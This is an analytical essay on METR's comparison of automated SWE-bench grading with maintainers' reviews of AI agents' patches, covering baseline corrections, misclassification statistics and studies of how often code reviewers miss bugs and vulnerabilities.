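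For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes. A maintainer who requested changes also gave the main reason: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The form also asked how much progress the patch had made towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, how long the review took, how long a proper patch would take to write from scratch, and how confident the maintainer was. The progress question is worth including in other panels because it takes only a few seconds per patch and the answers proved quite informative about the golden baseline.

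A maintainer could see the same issue up to six times, once for each model and once for the golden patch, and might grow harsher or more lenient along the way. To limit this, the patches arrived in waves that never contained the same issue twice. METR estimated that acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 points. That is well within chance, but the data can't exclude a real drift of several points per wave. Because each wave mixed the models, drift would mostly have added noise rather than favoured one model.

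Most patches that failed the automated grader got no review, and the study counted them as refused. This saves maintainers time, but it assumes that the grader never fails a patch that a maintainer would take. The 31 failing patches that maintainers did review, which covered 27 issues, provide a check on that assumption. The maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%), and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But this check is weaker than it looks, because the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later spot check rather than a random draw, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%.

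### The gap between the grader and the maintainers

METR compares the share of patches that passed the grader with the share that the maintainers accepted, before and after dividing the maintainers' share by the golden baseline. The grader's scores need no adjustment because all the golden patches pass it. The last column below shows how many more percentage points a year the models gained with the grader than with the maintainers.

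| Results included | Gap in points (standard error) | Grader's extra gain per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, before dividing | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All, after dividing | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

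The bottom four rows also show figures after the division. The first two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the agents' patches and the maintainers accepted about 23%, which rises to about 33% when divided by 68%. The maintainers therefore refused about 60% of the patches that passed the grader, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. The summary's adjusted figure of "roughly half" is somewhat high, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

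The gap appears in all three projects, but it is more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn. pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether the project has stricter standards or the reviewer is personally stricter. The two scikit-learn reviewers received their patches at random, so comparing their acceptance rates would show whether one was harsher.

The standard errors are also too small for a claim about maintainers in general, because they leave out the uncertainty from having only four reviewers. METR computed its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the patches at random and measures how much the result varies. This accounts for chance in which patches were sampled, but not in which maintainers answered the email. It also treats five attempts at one hard issue as five unrelated patches.

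The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing to fix the issue. Many attempts that would have failed the grader with earlier models passed it with Claude Opus 4 and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

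Complaints about a patch's quality are partly a matter of taste, but another person can check a complaint that the patch doesn't work. If the maintainer is right, somebody can write a test that the patch fails. A panel could, with little effort, try to write such a test for every patch rejected as not working, and so learn which rejections revealed a gap in the benchmark's tests and which were the reviewer's mistake. In its study, METR accepted the maintainers' stated reasons without testing them.

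METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR considers the difference robust but the exact values uncertain, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the fitted curve has to extend beyond them. In its description, METR also doesn't mention adjusting for the golden baseline. If it made no adjustment, the panel would have rejected about a third of even the golden patches, which would make a 50% success rate much harder to reach than it sounds.

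### Did the maintainers see any progress?

There is only weak evidence that models improved more slowly when judged by maintainers than when scored by the grader. The adjusted difference of 9.6 points a year is significant only at the 10% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release, and it reverses on scikit-learn. METR treats the result as only suggestive.

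Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the merge rates by fitting each to all the language models but one and predicting the merge rate of the one left out. A flat line predicts best, with an error score of 0.0100, followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129).

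With five models, this test can't support that conclusion. When the earliest or latest model is left out, the rising line has to be extrapolated from four noisy points, and it can easily predict the omitted model less accurately than a flat line even if the true trend is upwards. The flatness during 2025 is also partly due to GPT-5, whose horizon based on the maintainers' verdicts was two minutes, compared with six, four and eight for that year's Claude models. The two trend differences for the full sample imply that the maintainers' raw acceptance rate rose by about 12 points a year on the fitted line. That slope is also very uncertain, but there is no good reason to prefer a slope of zero.

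Testing newer models would settle the matter faster than analyzing these five further. METR's *Notes*, the list of its shorter research updates, shows no later maintainer panel up to mid-November 2026, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains the newest model in this series. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, argued on X that even a two- to tenfold gap in performance closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. This may be right, but it would take a further argument to show that a doubling time on automated benchmarks also applies to maintainers' verdicts.

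The researchers think better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards, and they don't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. They also warn that open-source standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. They don't claim to compare agents with humans on equal terms, since a golden patch usually reflects feedback that the agents never got. The study has no acceptance rate for humans' first drafts. A commenter in a discussion thread, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, guessed that projects might accept fewer than half of those on the first pass.

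### What it means to refuse a golden patch

The maintainers refused 15 of the 47 golden patches, and there are at least four possible reasons.

Some refusals are probably noise. The same person might have accepted the patch on another day, or the other scikit-learn maintainer might have accepted it. A panel can test for this by showing a patch to the same person twice or to two people, as a later section discusses. Adjusting by the baseline works best for this noise because it should affect agents' good patches about as often as golden ones.

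The issues are old, and project standards may also have changed since then. If a project has tightened its rules on naming or documentation, its maintainers will find fault with code they used to accept. If they apply today's rules to everything, they will mark down the agents' patches too, and the adjustment will again roughly correct for this. The correction may not be exact, because agents that learned from more recent code might follow the newer rules more often than the original contributor did.

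The missing tools could also lower the baseline. Without continuous integration, cautious maintainers may request changes simply because they can't run the code through the usual checks. If so, maintainers at their normal work might well accept more than this panel's 68%. It would be a mistake to quote that figure as the rate at which open-source projects recognise good code.

Finally, some golden patches may never have been very good. A maintainer may have merged them in a hurry, or accepted a known flaw because the bug was urgent. Cognition's audits, described in the previous section, found problems in code that well-known projects had merged. If the panel rejects such a patch, it is right to do so, and counting the rejection as an error makes the reviewers look less reliable than they are.

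Maintainers' memory could have the opposite effect, since those who remember a golden patch, or remember that the project solved the issue that way, may accept it more readily. If so, the baseline for unfamiliar good code is below 68%, and the agents' scores should have been adjusted upward by more than they were.

In their progress ratings, the maintainers put the golden patches at 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. That is about 40 patches, but they accepted only 32, so at least eight of the 15 refused patches were at least 80% finished in the reviewer's own opinion. The refused patches must also have averaged at least about 69%, since the overall average would otherwise fall below 90% even if every accepted patch had been rated 100%.

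Most of the refusals thus look like requests for a last correction, and the reviewers can't have considered many golden patches plain failures. METR concludes that subjective judgment plays a role in whether a nearly finished patch is accepted. That is plausible, but the ratings can't distinguish subjectivity from a higher standard that all of the project's maintainers now share, since either would lead reviewers to refuse such patches.

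Small complaints explain only part of the gap between the grader and the maintainers. When the researchers counted a patch as a success if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way there, the gap before any adjustment fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the raw gap therefore comes from patches that the reviewers thought nearly ready, many of which might have needed only one more round of comments. The other two-thirds comes from patches that passed every test but that the reviewers thought still needed substantial work.

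### Dividing by the golden baseline

METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rate for a model's patches by the golden baseline. In its example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and the baseline is 68%, so the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

This is a ratio of two acceptance rates. The panel accepted the model's patches half as often as it accepted merged human work, and stating that requires no assumptions. People will naturally also take the ratio to mean that 50% of the model's patches are good and that the panel wrongly rejected some of them. That is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the baseline and the assumptions behind it.

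With 32 acceptances out of 47, a standard 95% interval for the true baseline rate runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing the agent's 34% by each end gives about 63% and 43%, so its corrected rate of 50% could be anywhere in that range even if the 34% were exact.

The 34% is also uncertain. If it came from 95 patches, sampling error in those patches alone would make the adjusted score uncertain by about 14 points in each direction. Including the baseline's sampling error would raise that to about 17 points. METR states that its intervals leave out the baseline's uncertainty.

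The study's main finding holds despite this. With the levels given earlier, the adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the baseline were 54% and about 29 points if it were 80%. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were around 40%, far below the range consistent with the 47 reviews. Comparisons between individual models are less reliable when they depend on the size of the adjustment.

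Reviewing more golden patches makes the baseline more precise for little extra work. METR's panel reviewed only half of them, to save time. Reviewing the other half would have added about 48 reviews to the maintainers' 343, a 14% increase, and narrowed the baseline's uncertainty from about ±13 points to about ±9. A panel would need over 300 golden patches to narrow it to ±5.

### Allowing for bad code that the panel accepts

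Dividing by the baseline corrects for false rejections but not for false acceptances. In the first section's invented table of 100 patches, 60 are good and 40 are bad. The reviewer accepts 80% of the good patches and 25% of the bad ones, which makes 58 acceptances. Dividing 58% by 80% gives an estimate of 72.5% good patches. This is too high because the 58 acceptances include ten bad patches, which the division scales up along with the good ones.

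The remedy comes from medicine, where the same problem arises when a screening test misses some sick people and raises false alarms about some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation. Translated to code review, it starts from the fact that acceptances come from two places:

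```
raw acceptance = (share of good patches × acceptance rate for good patches)
               + (share of bad patches × acceptance rate for bad patches)
```

The acceptance rate for bad patches is the false acceptance rate. The golden baseline stands in for the acceptance rate for good patches. The two shares add up to 100%, so the only unknown is the share of good patches, and solving for it gives:

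```
share of good patches = (raw acceptance − false acceptance)
                      / (golden baseline − false acceptance)
```

With the numbers from the table, this gives (58 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 33 / 55 = 60%, which is correct. If the false acceptance rate is zero, the formula is just the overall acceptance rate divided by the acceptance rate for good code.

If the panel also accepts 10% of bad patches, the estimate for the model with 34% raw acceptance becomes (34 − 10) / (68 − 10) = 24 / 58, or about 41% instead of 50%. The 10% is hypothetical. METR's panel gives no figure for false acceptance, because golden patches can only show how reviewers treat code that is supposed to be good. Measuring false acceptance requires giving reviewers code with known defects, as the next section describes.

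Correcting for false acceptances lowers the estimate for any model that scores below the golden baseline. METR's division omits this correction, so it overstates the agents' performance and, in this respect, understates the headline gap.

Golden patches of doubtful quality have a similar effect. The formula needs the panel's acceptance rate for good patches. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines the medical equivalent on samples known with certainty to be positive, but a merged patch isn't certain to be good. Suppose a fifth of the golden patches deserved refusal and the panel refused them all. If it accepted 68 of every 100 golden patches, it accepted 68 of the 80 good ones, so the formula should use 85% instead of 68%. The next table applies these invented assumptions to the same raw score of 34%.

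| Assumption about the panel and the golden patches | Estimated share of good patches |
|---|---|
| No false acceptances, all golden patches good | 34 / 68 = 50% |
| 10% false acceptance, all golden patches good | 24 / 58 = 41% |
| No false acceptances, a fifth of golden patches bad | 34 / 85 = 40% |
| 10% false acceptance, a fifth of golden patches bad | 24 / 72.5 = 33% |

In the last row, the panel accepts 10% of the bad golden patches, or two in every 100 golden patches. The other 66 acceptances come from the 80 good ones, a rate of 82.5%. Subtracting the 10% rate for bad patches leaves 72.5 percentage points. The raw verdicts are the same in all four rows, so a report that gives only the 50% figure relies on two unstated assumptions.

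In METR's study, the maintainers never read most of the patches that failed the grader, so they could not have wrongly accepted any of those. The formula should therefore be applied only to the patches that people reviewed, with the automatic rejections added afterwards. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches. Assuming a 10% false acceptance rate, about (40 − 10) / 58 = 52% of the passing patches were good. Since 58% of all patches passed, about 30% of all the agents' patches were good. Plain division gives 33%. Putting the overall acceptance rate of 23% straight into the formula would give (23 − 10) / 58 = 22%, which is much too low because it subtracts false acceptances from patches that nobody reviewed.

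### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that the panel's error rates are the same for the patches under study as for the patches used to measure them. Here, that means the panel rejects good agent-written code as often as good code in golden patches. The rates could differ because the golden patches in METR's sample change only about 17 lines on average, and reviewers may find more to object to in a longer patch that does the same job correctly. Reviewers may also dislike an agent's style even when the project has no rule against it.

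The estimate also becomes less reliable as reviewers get worse at telling good code from bad, because the formula divides by the difference between their acceptance rates for good and bad patches. At 68% and 10%, the difference is 58 points, so the formula multiplies any error in the raw acceptance rate by 100 / 58, or about 1.7. If the panel accepted 40% of bad patches, the difference would be 28 points and the multiplier about 3.6. If it accepted good and bad patches equally often, the denominator would be zero and the verdicts would contain no information about quality.

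The correction can give a result below 0% or above 100%. A model with 8% raw acceptance would get (8 − 10) / 58, or about −3%, and one with 72% would get about 107%. Edwards and colleagues point out that this happens when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed rate, whatever the true share. In a small sample, chance may explain it. Otherwise, one of the error rates is wrong for these patches, and it is better to find out which than to round the result to 0 or 100%.

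### One baseline for five models

METR's study applies a single golden baseline to all five models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines a similar practice with AI judges, which mark other models' answers as right or wrong. Researchers have begun to correct these judges' results with Rogan and Gladen's formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model is convenient. Fiedler shows that reusing them can produce badly wrong estimates if the judge separates good answers from bad better for one model than for another.

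In one of Fiedler's simulations, the second model was truly five points better than the first, and the judge only weakly separated the first model's good answers from its bad ones. As the judge became better at marking the second model's answers than the first's, the correction shared by both models moved further from the truth, until it was less accurate than no correction. Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions in two subjects. In biology, an AI judge from Mistral accepted Qwen's right answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but accepted Gemma's right answers only 9 points more often. In the harder subject, a shared correction made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence.

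The algebra is the same when the judge is a maintainer. Suppose 50% of agent A's patches are good and 55% of agent B's. The panel accepts 10% of bad patches from either agent. It accepts 68% of A's good patches but only 50% of B's, because B writes in an unfamiliar style that reviewers mistake for a fault. The raw acceptance rates are 39% for A and 32% for B. Correcting both rates with the shared baseline gives estimates of 50% and 38%. B is actually five points better, but the raw rates put it seven points behind A, and the correction widens that gap to twelve.

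This matters for METR's finding that GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. The finding may be true, but humans wrote all of the panel's golden patches, so we can't use them to tell whether the reviewers were equally fair to good code from each model.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, reporting the rates and their differences, and using the same correction for all models only if the differences are small. This is difficult for a maintainer panel because it requires patches from each model whose quality has been established independently of the panel's verdict. A researcher could do a partial version by choosing, for each model, 20 or 30 patches that two outside experts have examined closely and agree on, and mixing them in with the others. With so few patches, the check would detect only large differences in how the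 panel treats the models, but those are also the differences that would reverse a ranking.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A small calibration sample can dominate the corrected result. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) surveyed in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that supplied the test's error rates included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. Because of that one false positive, correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If a panel's false acceptance rate were measured on 32 bad patches, one wrongly accepted patch could similarly shift the corrected estimate.

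Many published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines four standard methods, three of which treat the error rates as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own method, allows for their uncertainty but performs poorly because it uses a rough approximation to build the interval.

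A bootstrap that redraws the calibration data along with everything else avoids both problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to study reviews of scientific papers. An AI model judged whether pairs of review comments made a similar point, and the researchers checked its judgments on 164 pairs. They then redrew the 82 papers at random, keeping each paper's comment pairs together, redrew the model's error rates to reflect the size of the 164-pair check, and applied the formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

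A maintainer panel can use nearly the same procedure. In each round, the researcher redraws the issues, keeping all the patches for an issue together, then redraws the golden patches and the patches with known defects. The researcher then computes the corrected score from that round's three rates. Redrawing whole issues avoids treating five attempts at one hard issue as unrelated. If the panel has four reviewers, redrawing cannot show how a fifth would have judged the patches, so the report should state that the interval applies only to those four people.

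## Measuring the bugs and vulnerabilities that reviewers miss

The last section used an invented figure of 10% to correct a panel's verdicts for false acceptances, because METR had not measured how often its maintainers accepted bad code. Researchers can measure this in two ways. They can add known bugs or vulnerabilities (seeded defects) to code, give the code to reviewers and count how many defects they find. They can also start from post-merge bugs, which are found after a project has accepted a change, and trace each one back to the review where it was missed.

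Seeding code with defects gives a true detection rate because the researcher knows how many defects there were to find. But the rate applies only to defects like the planted ones, and the reviewers are usually unfamiliar with the code and will never have to maintain it. Tracing bugs back to the reviews that missed them covers real reviews by people who knew the project. However, it includes only bugs that somebody has found, and the researcher still has to work out how many bugs the same reviewers caught.

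The patch from the averaging example returns zero whenever anything goes wrong. If a researcher shows it to 20 reviewers and 12 notice the problem, the detection rate for that flaw is 60%, but the rate for another flaw could be very different. If a project has merged the patch, tracing will count it as a miss only if a user later notices a suspicious average of zero and reports it.

### What reviewers find when nobody mentions security

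For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) recruited developers online to review a 160-line Java change that handled registration for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. When a database query failed, the code wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The code also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that specialists have long considered broken. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

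The analysis covers 150 people, of whom 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily. Overall, 37% found the logged password and 53% found MD5. These percentages are far too high as an estimate of what happens in an ordinary review, because more than three quarters of the participants had instructions to look for security problems. Chance decided who got which instructions:

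| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The first row is closest to normal practice. It covers only 33 people, so the true detection rate could be as high as about 16% for the logged password and anywhere from roughly 10% to 40% for MD5. Nobody in that group found both.

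Braz and colleagues write that the instruction increased the probability of detection eight times, but the eightfold rise is in the odds. Eight of the 33 people without the instruction found at least one flaw and 25 found neither, which makes the odds 8 to 25. In the other three groups together the odds were 84 to 33, about eight times higher. The probability of finding at least one flaw went from 24% to 72%, so it tripled. (It could hardly have gone up eightfold from 24%.)

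The checklists did not significantly improve detection beyond the instruction alone, even the short one in which every item was relevant to the change. A few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. The groups were also too small to rule out a checklist changing detection of MD5 by 20 percentage points. One sentence of instruction takes almost no effort and had a large effect, so a panel should try that before anyone writes a checklist.

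Uninstructed participants most often said they had missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience, but that can't be the whole explanation. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the uninstructed ones presumably knew about as much as the others, and the instruction alone raised detection by about 40 percentage points. Roughly half of those who missed MD5 would therefore probably have found it if asked to look.

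Reviewers may not realise how little they focus on security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. Nine mentioned security when asked which kinds of issue they focused on in reviews. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

METR's review form had no separate question about security, so a panel like this would probably overlook many vulnerabilities. Reviewers should be told to check for security problems if their verdicts will be used as evidence that the code is safe, but they should work as they normally do if the verdicts are meant to predict what a project would merge.

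### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a Java change for managing employees' holidays. The change came in two versions, each with a flaw caused by not checking its input.

Eighty of the participants reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, a standard textbook vulnerability. The code pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, so anyone who typed query language in place of an ID could change what the query did. The other 66 reviewed a version in which an employee could buy a negative number of holidays and get money back. The researchers didn't mention security until everyone had finished reviewing. They then said that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its type, and invited people who had missed it to look again.

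| | SQL injection | Negative holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection (13 of 28), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw. Several who never found the negative holidays mistook a different bug for the vulnerability. A general reminder seems to help much more when reviewers already know the kind of attack than when they have to work out the flaw from scratch.

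The researchers had also planted that different bug, an ordinary mistake in the handling of a corner case, to check that the participants were making an effort. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants (52%), who were mostly experienced developers, found it in a change of roughly 140 lines. Nobody found it in the second review. The 52% figure is probably the more useful one for judging agents' patches, since a false acceptance can just as well involve an ordinary bug as a security hole.

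Across the two experiments, reviewers who were told nothing about security detected the planted vulnerabilities at rates of 65%, 21%, 21% and 3%. Because these rates vary so widely, any single figure for how many vulnerabilities reviewers catch depends mostly on which ones the researcher planted.

Reviewers told to concentrate on security still miss vulnerabilities. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) cites a 2013 experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience did no better than the others. Developers who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist.

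So part of what looks like skill may be a readiness to object. A reviewer who objects to everything will never accept a bad patch, but will also reject every good one. Researchers should therefore measure false acceptances and the golden baseline on the same panel of reviewers. If they take the first number from a strict group and the second from a lenient one, the correction won't fit either group.

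### Missing a flaw and accepting the patch

These experiments measured whether a participant's comments pointed to the flaw, but the correction formula uses the share of bad patches that the panel accepts. A reviewer can overlook the logged password and still reject the patch over a badly named function, or can comment on the use of MD5 and approve the change anyway. The finding that 97% of uninstructed reviewers missed the logged password doesn't imply a false acceptance rate of 97%.

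A study that plants defects in patches should record both whether each reviewer accepts the patch and whether they identify the defect. Suppose 40 reviewers see a flawed patch. Ten refuse it because of the flaw, 12 refuse it for some other reason, such as unclear names, and 18 accept it. The false acceptance rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%, but only a quarter of the reviewers found the flaw. If a developer trained a model on the refusals, 12 of the 22 would teach it about something other than the flaw. Those 12 reviewers might well accept the patch if its author fixed the names and resubmitted it without fixing the flaw.

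The participants also differed from reviewers at work, in ways that could make the experiments overstate or understate how much reviewers miss. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and in both experiments the researchers excluded participants who showed little sign of having done the review. In real projects, some approvals come from people who barely looked at the code. But the participants also had nothing at stake and had never seen the code before. A maintainer who will have to answer for a leak of passwords may read more carefully.

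### What reviewers of Chromium OS caught and missed

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) avoided the artificial setting by collecting 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS. The project requires a review of every change.

To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught, researchers searched the review comments for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "permission". They read the 7,572 matching comments and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out what looked like a real vulnerability and the code's author had either acknowledged it or changed the code.

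To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed, the researchers started with 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed. They used the version history, which records the change that last touched each line, to trace the lines in each fix back to the change that had probably introduced the flaw, and they checked the results by hand. This gave 374 flawed changes that had passed review.

The 890 vulnerabilities consist of 516 catches that the keyword search found and 374 misses that had come to light by 2019. Because this isn't a count of all the vulnerabilities that went through review, it doesn't show that reviewers caught 58% of them.

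Comparisons within the data are more reliable, provided they use odds. Suppose reviewers caught 40 flaws and missed 20 in bug fixes, and caught 20 and missed 40 in other changes. The odds of a catch are 2 for bug fixes and 0.5 for the rest, a ratio of 4. If half of the misses in each group haven't been discovered yet, the odds appear to be 4 and 1. The ratio is still 4, although the apparent overall detection rate has risen from 50% to 67%. Medical researchers use the same property when they compare patients who have a rare disease with people who don't.

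In the real data, the odds that reviewers caught a flaw were 4.55 times higher when the change was a bug fix. The best predictor was the number of directories a change touched; the more it touched, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. They did better on files they had often reviewed before, and somewhat better when they and the author had reviewed a lot of each other's work. They also caught more in reviews that took longer. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference.

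Reviewers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to spot security flaws. Projects may also send their most active reviewers the hardest changes, and a study of past records can't fully separate these explanations. In the 2021 experiment on input checking, where everyone with the same version saw the same code, people who reviewed more often were more likely to find the flaw. This casts doubt on the idea that experience is harmful, though the two studies measured experience differently.

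The types of flaw differed even more sharply than the circumstances of the review:

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a memory size | 65 | 17 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
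| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer needs to understand to spot each kind of vulnerability. A reviewer can see a dangerous function in a single line, but may have to follow a piece of memory through several files, most of them not in the diff, to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

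This is plausible, but the search method probably exaggerates the contrast. Some of the 105 words are the names of dangerous functions, so the search was almost certain to find a comment warning against one of them. A comment such as "what if this is negative?" contains none of the words, so the search would miss it, even though it may have prevented a vulnerability due to unchecked input. The vulnerabilities that reviewers missed came from the project's list of security bugs, so finding them didn't depend on anyone's choice of words. The researchers argue that catches missing from their search don't affect the results, but that holds only if the search missed all types about equally, which seems unlikely.

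Di Biase and colleagues used a similar method on Chromium, the browser from which Google builds Chrome. They compared 71 security problems that reviewers had caught with 114 that they had missed (the paper's abstract swaps the two numbers). They also read 1,155 randomly chosen reviewer comments and found that about 1% concerned security. Their findings agree only partly with those from Chromium OS. They saw early signs that reviews with more than two reviewers did better. They list buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, among the problems that reviewers tended to miss, but in Chromium OS reviewers caught 42 of the 58 flaws in the closest category. The projects, classifications and samples differ, so neither list is a general ranking of what reviewers can see.

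I think reviewers' weakness on unchecked input does appear in both the experiments and the field data. In Chromium OS, 72 of the 81 cases got past review, and 52 of the 66 people in the experiment overlooked the negative holidays. But most people found the SQL injection, which is also a case of unchecked input. The category matters less than whether the reviewer has seen that particular attack before.

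Code review can do a lot of good even when reviewers miss this much. Braz and colleagues cite work by Thompson and Wagner, who examined more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. But review can still be a poor basis for declaring that a particular patch has no vulnerabilities.

### Old vulnerabilities that AI systems found

Tracing depends on someone eventually finding the bug, and until recently that took a skilled person or luck. In 2026, AI systems began finding old vulnerabilities in large numbers.

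Firefox is the best-documented case because the project itself confirmed and fixed the flaws. In March, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser, 14 of them high-severity. A member of Anthropic's security team said that researchers had scrutinised this code for decades and that automated tools had continuously tested it with random input. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then tried a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that this model found another 271 unknown vulnerabilities, some of them up to 20 years old.

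Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how AI-generated security reports improved within a few months. Earlier reports to open-source projects had mostly been plausible but wrong, easy to generate and slow for a maintainer to refute. In the newer set-up, the AI writes and runs a test for each suspected bug before reporting it, which removes many of the false alarms.

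Anthropic makes wider claims for the same model, reporting that it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It says many were ten or twenty years old and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also reports a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an incentive to present it as powerful. Most of the vulnerabilities were still undisclosed when Anthropic made the claim, so outsiders could check only the ones that projects had already patched.

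These discoveries show that vulnerabilities can survive years of human attention, but not how often reviewers miss them. Nobody has compared the 271 Firefox bugs with the number that reviewers stopped over the same 20 years, and a project may have accepted its oldest code before it began reviewing every change. Reviewing a single change is also a much narrower job than searching a whole codebase for vulnerabilities.

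Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, PC Gamer reports. This fits the experiments, in which many people found a flaw only when they had a reason to look for it. But elite researchers are scarce and don't review every pull request.

The discoveries make it harder to measure reviewers by tracing. Suppose reviewers at a project caught 80 vulnerabilities and 20 others surfaced later, so they appear to have caught 80%. If an AI search of the code then finds 60 more, the figure drops to 50%, although the reviewers did nothing differently. If Paul and colleagues repeated their Chromium OS study after such a search, they would probably find more misses, perhaps of other types.

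The same problem affects comparisons between AI-written and human-written code. Most pull requests from AI agents are recent, so their bugs have had little time to surface, while people have been finding bugs in the older human code for years. A fair comparison needs changes of about the same age from the same project, and an equally thorough search for bugs in both. If the project runs an AI bug-finder only on the agents' code, the agents will look worse for that reason alone.

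### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

When two reviewers read the same code independently, their findings can be used to estimate how many bugs both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 bugs and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that reviewer also finds half of all the bugs, then the 10 bugs must be half of the total:

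```
estimated total  = (found by first × found by second) / found by both
                 = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

different bugs found = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16
estimated unseen     = 20 − 16     = 4
```

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the overlap had been 5 instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 24, with 7 bugs unseen. The standard error is about three bugs by the usual formula, so the real total could easily be anywhere from 16 to about 25, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

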